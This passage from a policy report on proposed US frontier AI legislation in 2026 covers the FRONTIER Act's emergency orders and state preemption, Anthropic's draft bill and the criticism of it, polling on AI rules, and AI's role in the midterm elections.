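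Under the bill, a first order could last 45 days. Until the secretary made it final, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. Final orders would last 90 days and could be renewed. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days, so a similar order under the bill could also end before a court reviewed it. But the secretary would have to give the company reasons and notify Congress within three days. The bill would also bar officials, including the president, from using other laws to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid that limit by giving a different reason.

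The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a reportable incident under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill includes loss of control even when nobody is hurt. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, asked for added rules on containing models and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The bill has two provisions that supporters of strict rules may dislike. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to act again if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power. The bill would also ban states from imposing their own frontier rules on disclosure, audits or incident reports, which make up most of what California, New York and Illinois require. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*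 (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have suspended state laws for three years, but the ban in the July bill has no end date. In return, state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules in court, and states could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of progress partly to Trump's opposition to regulation.

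### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been quietly offering members of Congress its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The government would first have to prove that risk to a court, and the organizations that evaluate models would not need a license.

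Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act before a court reviews the decision, whereas Anthropic's draft could allow the model to stay on sale while a judge considered the evidence.

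The argument for going to court first is that it protects developers from arbitrary orders like the one that cut Anthropic off from its customers in June. But the draft is weaker than the proposal Anthropic's chief executive made that month, which would let the government block a model if tests found an unacceptable risk, imminent or not. Anthropic said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

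### What surveys measure

In three surveys from 2025, the difference between the parties depended a lot on the question. Gallup conducted one for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, and the Pew Research Center conducted the other two.

| Survey | Question, in short | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 9–15, 2025; 5,023 adults | Are you more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life? | 51% yes | 50% yes |
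| Gallup, April 25–May 5, 2025; 3,128 adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 88% yes | 79% yes |
| Pew, March 24–30, 2025; 3,605 adults | Do you trust the United States to regulate AI effectively? | 36% yes | 54% yes |

Republicans and Democrats were equally worried, and both strongly favored rules. Republicans trusted the government more to write them, probably in part because Trump had recently returned to office. All three surveys predate Claude Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, so opinions may have changed since.

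Support for rules falls when a survey question mentions a tradeoff. In the same Gallup survey, 97 percent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 80 percent chose rules over faster development. Even then, Gallup did not specify how much slower AI would develop, or whether China would slow down too. Someone could support "guardrails" but oppose both a one-year delay to a medical AI system and any limit that China did not accept, without contradicting themselves.

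The word "guardrails" also covers too many kinds of rules. A parent worried about chatbots, a programmer worried about layoffs and a voter worried about biological weapons could all say they support guardrails, though the FRONTIER Act would do little about chatbots or layoffs. To find out how many people support that bill, a pollster would have to describe its audits, emergency orders and limits on state laws.

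In a Gallup poll from May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek. Their opposition may reflect concern about noise, water or electricity bills, so it is weak evidence of whether they want the government to test AI models.

### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January, they will lead the committees, choose which bills reach a vote, and be able to demand documents and testimony from AI companies and officials. In early December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) described the party as preparing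 to address AI's most serious dangers.

Democrats still cannot pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Democrats would hold only 54 seats if they gained seven and lost none. Trump can also veto a bill, and Democrats could not override him without Republican votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favor lighter rules. Hashim predicted that a frontier AI law would pass in early 2027 and that Trump might even sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

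Several 2026 midterm results suggest that AI mattered to voters. Democrats who took hard-line positions against data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate halt to new data centers. Political groups funded by the AI industry also struggled to win the races they spent money on, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

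Voters were also angry about prices, corruption and the war with Iran, so these results do not show that AI decided the election. *Democrats Seize Congress, Statehouses in Referendum on the Economy* (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026) treats data centers as one issue among several. A candidate who opposed data centers may have won because of the national swing against Republicans.

Newsweek's strongest figure is that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. This also means little unless we know how many other House Republicans were boosters. If 80 percent of House Republicans were boosters and AI had no effect on who lost, we would expect 12 boosters among 15 losers, and there would be 13 or more about 40 percent of the time. A better test would compare similar districts with and without a proposed data center.

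Local ballot measures are more direct evidence because they concerned only data centers. Voters approved bans or restrictions in at least 38 places, according to Newsroom America. Those votes show that many communities want control over where companies build data centers, but the measures did not address whether anyone should test, audit or shut down the models that run in them.
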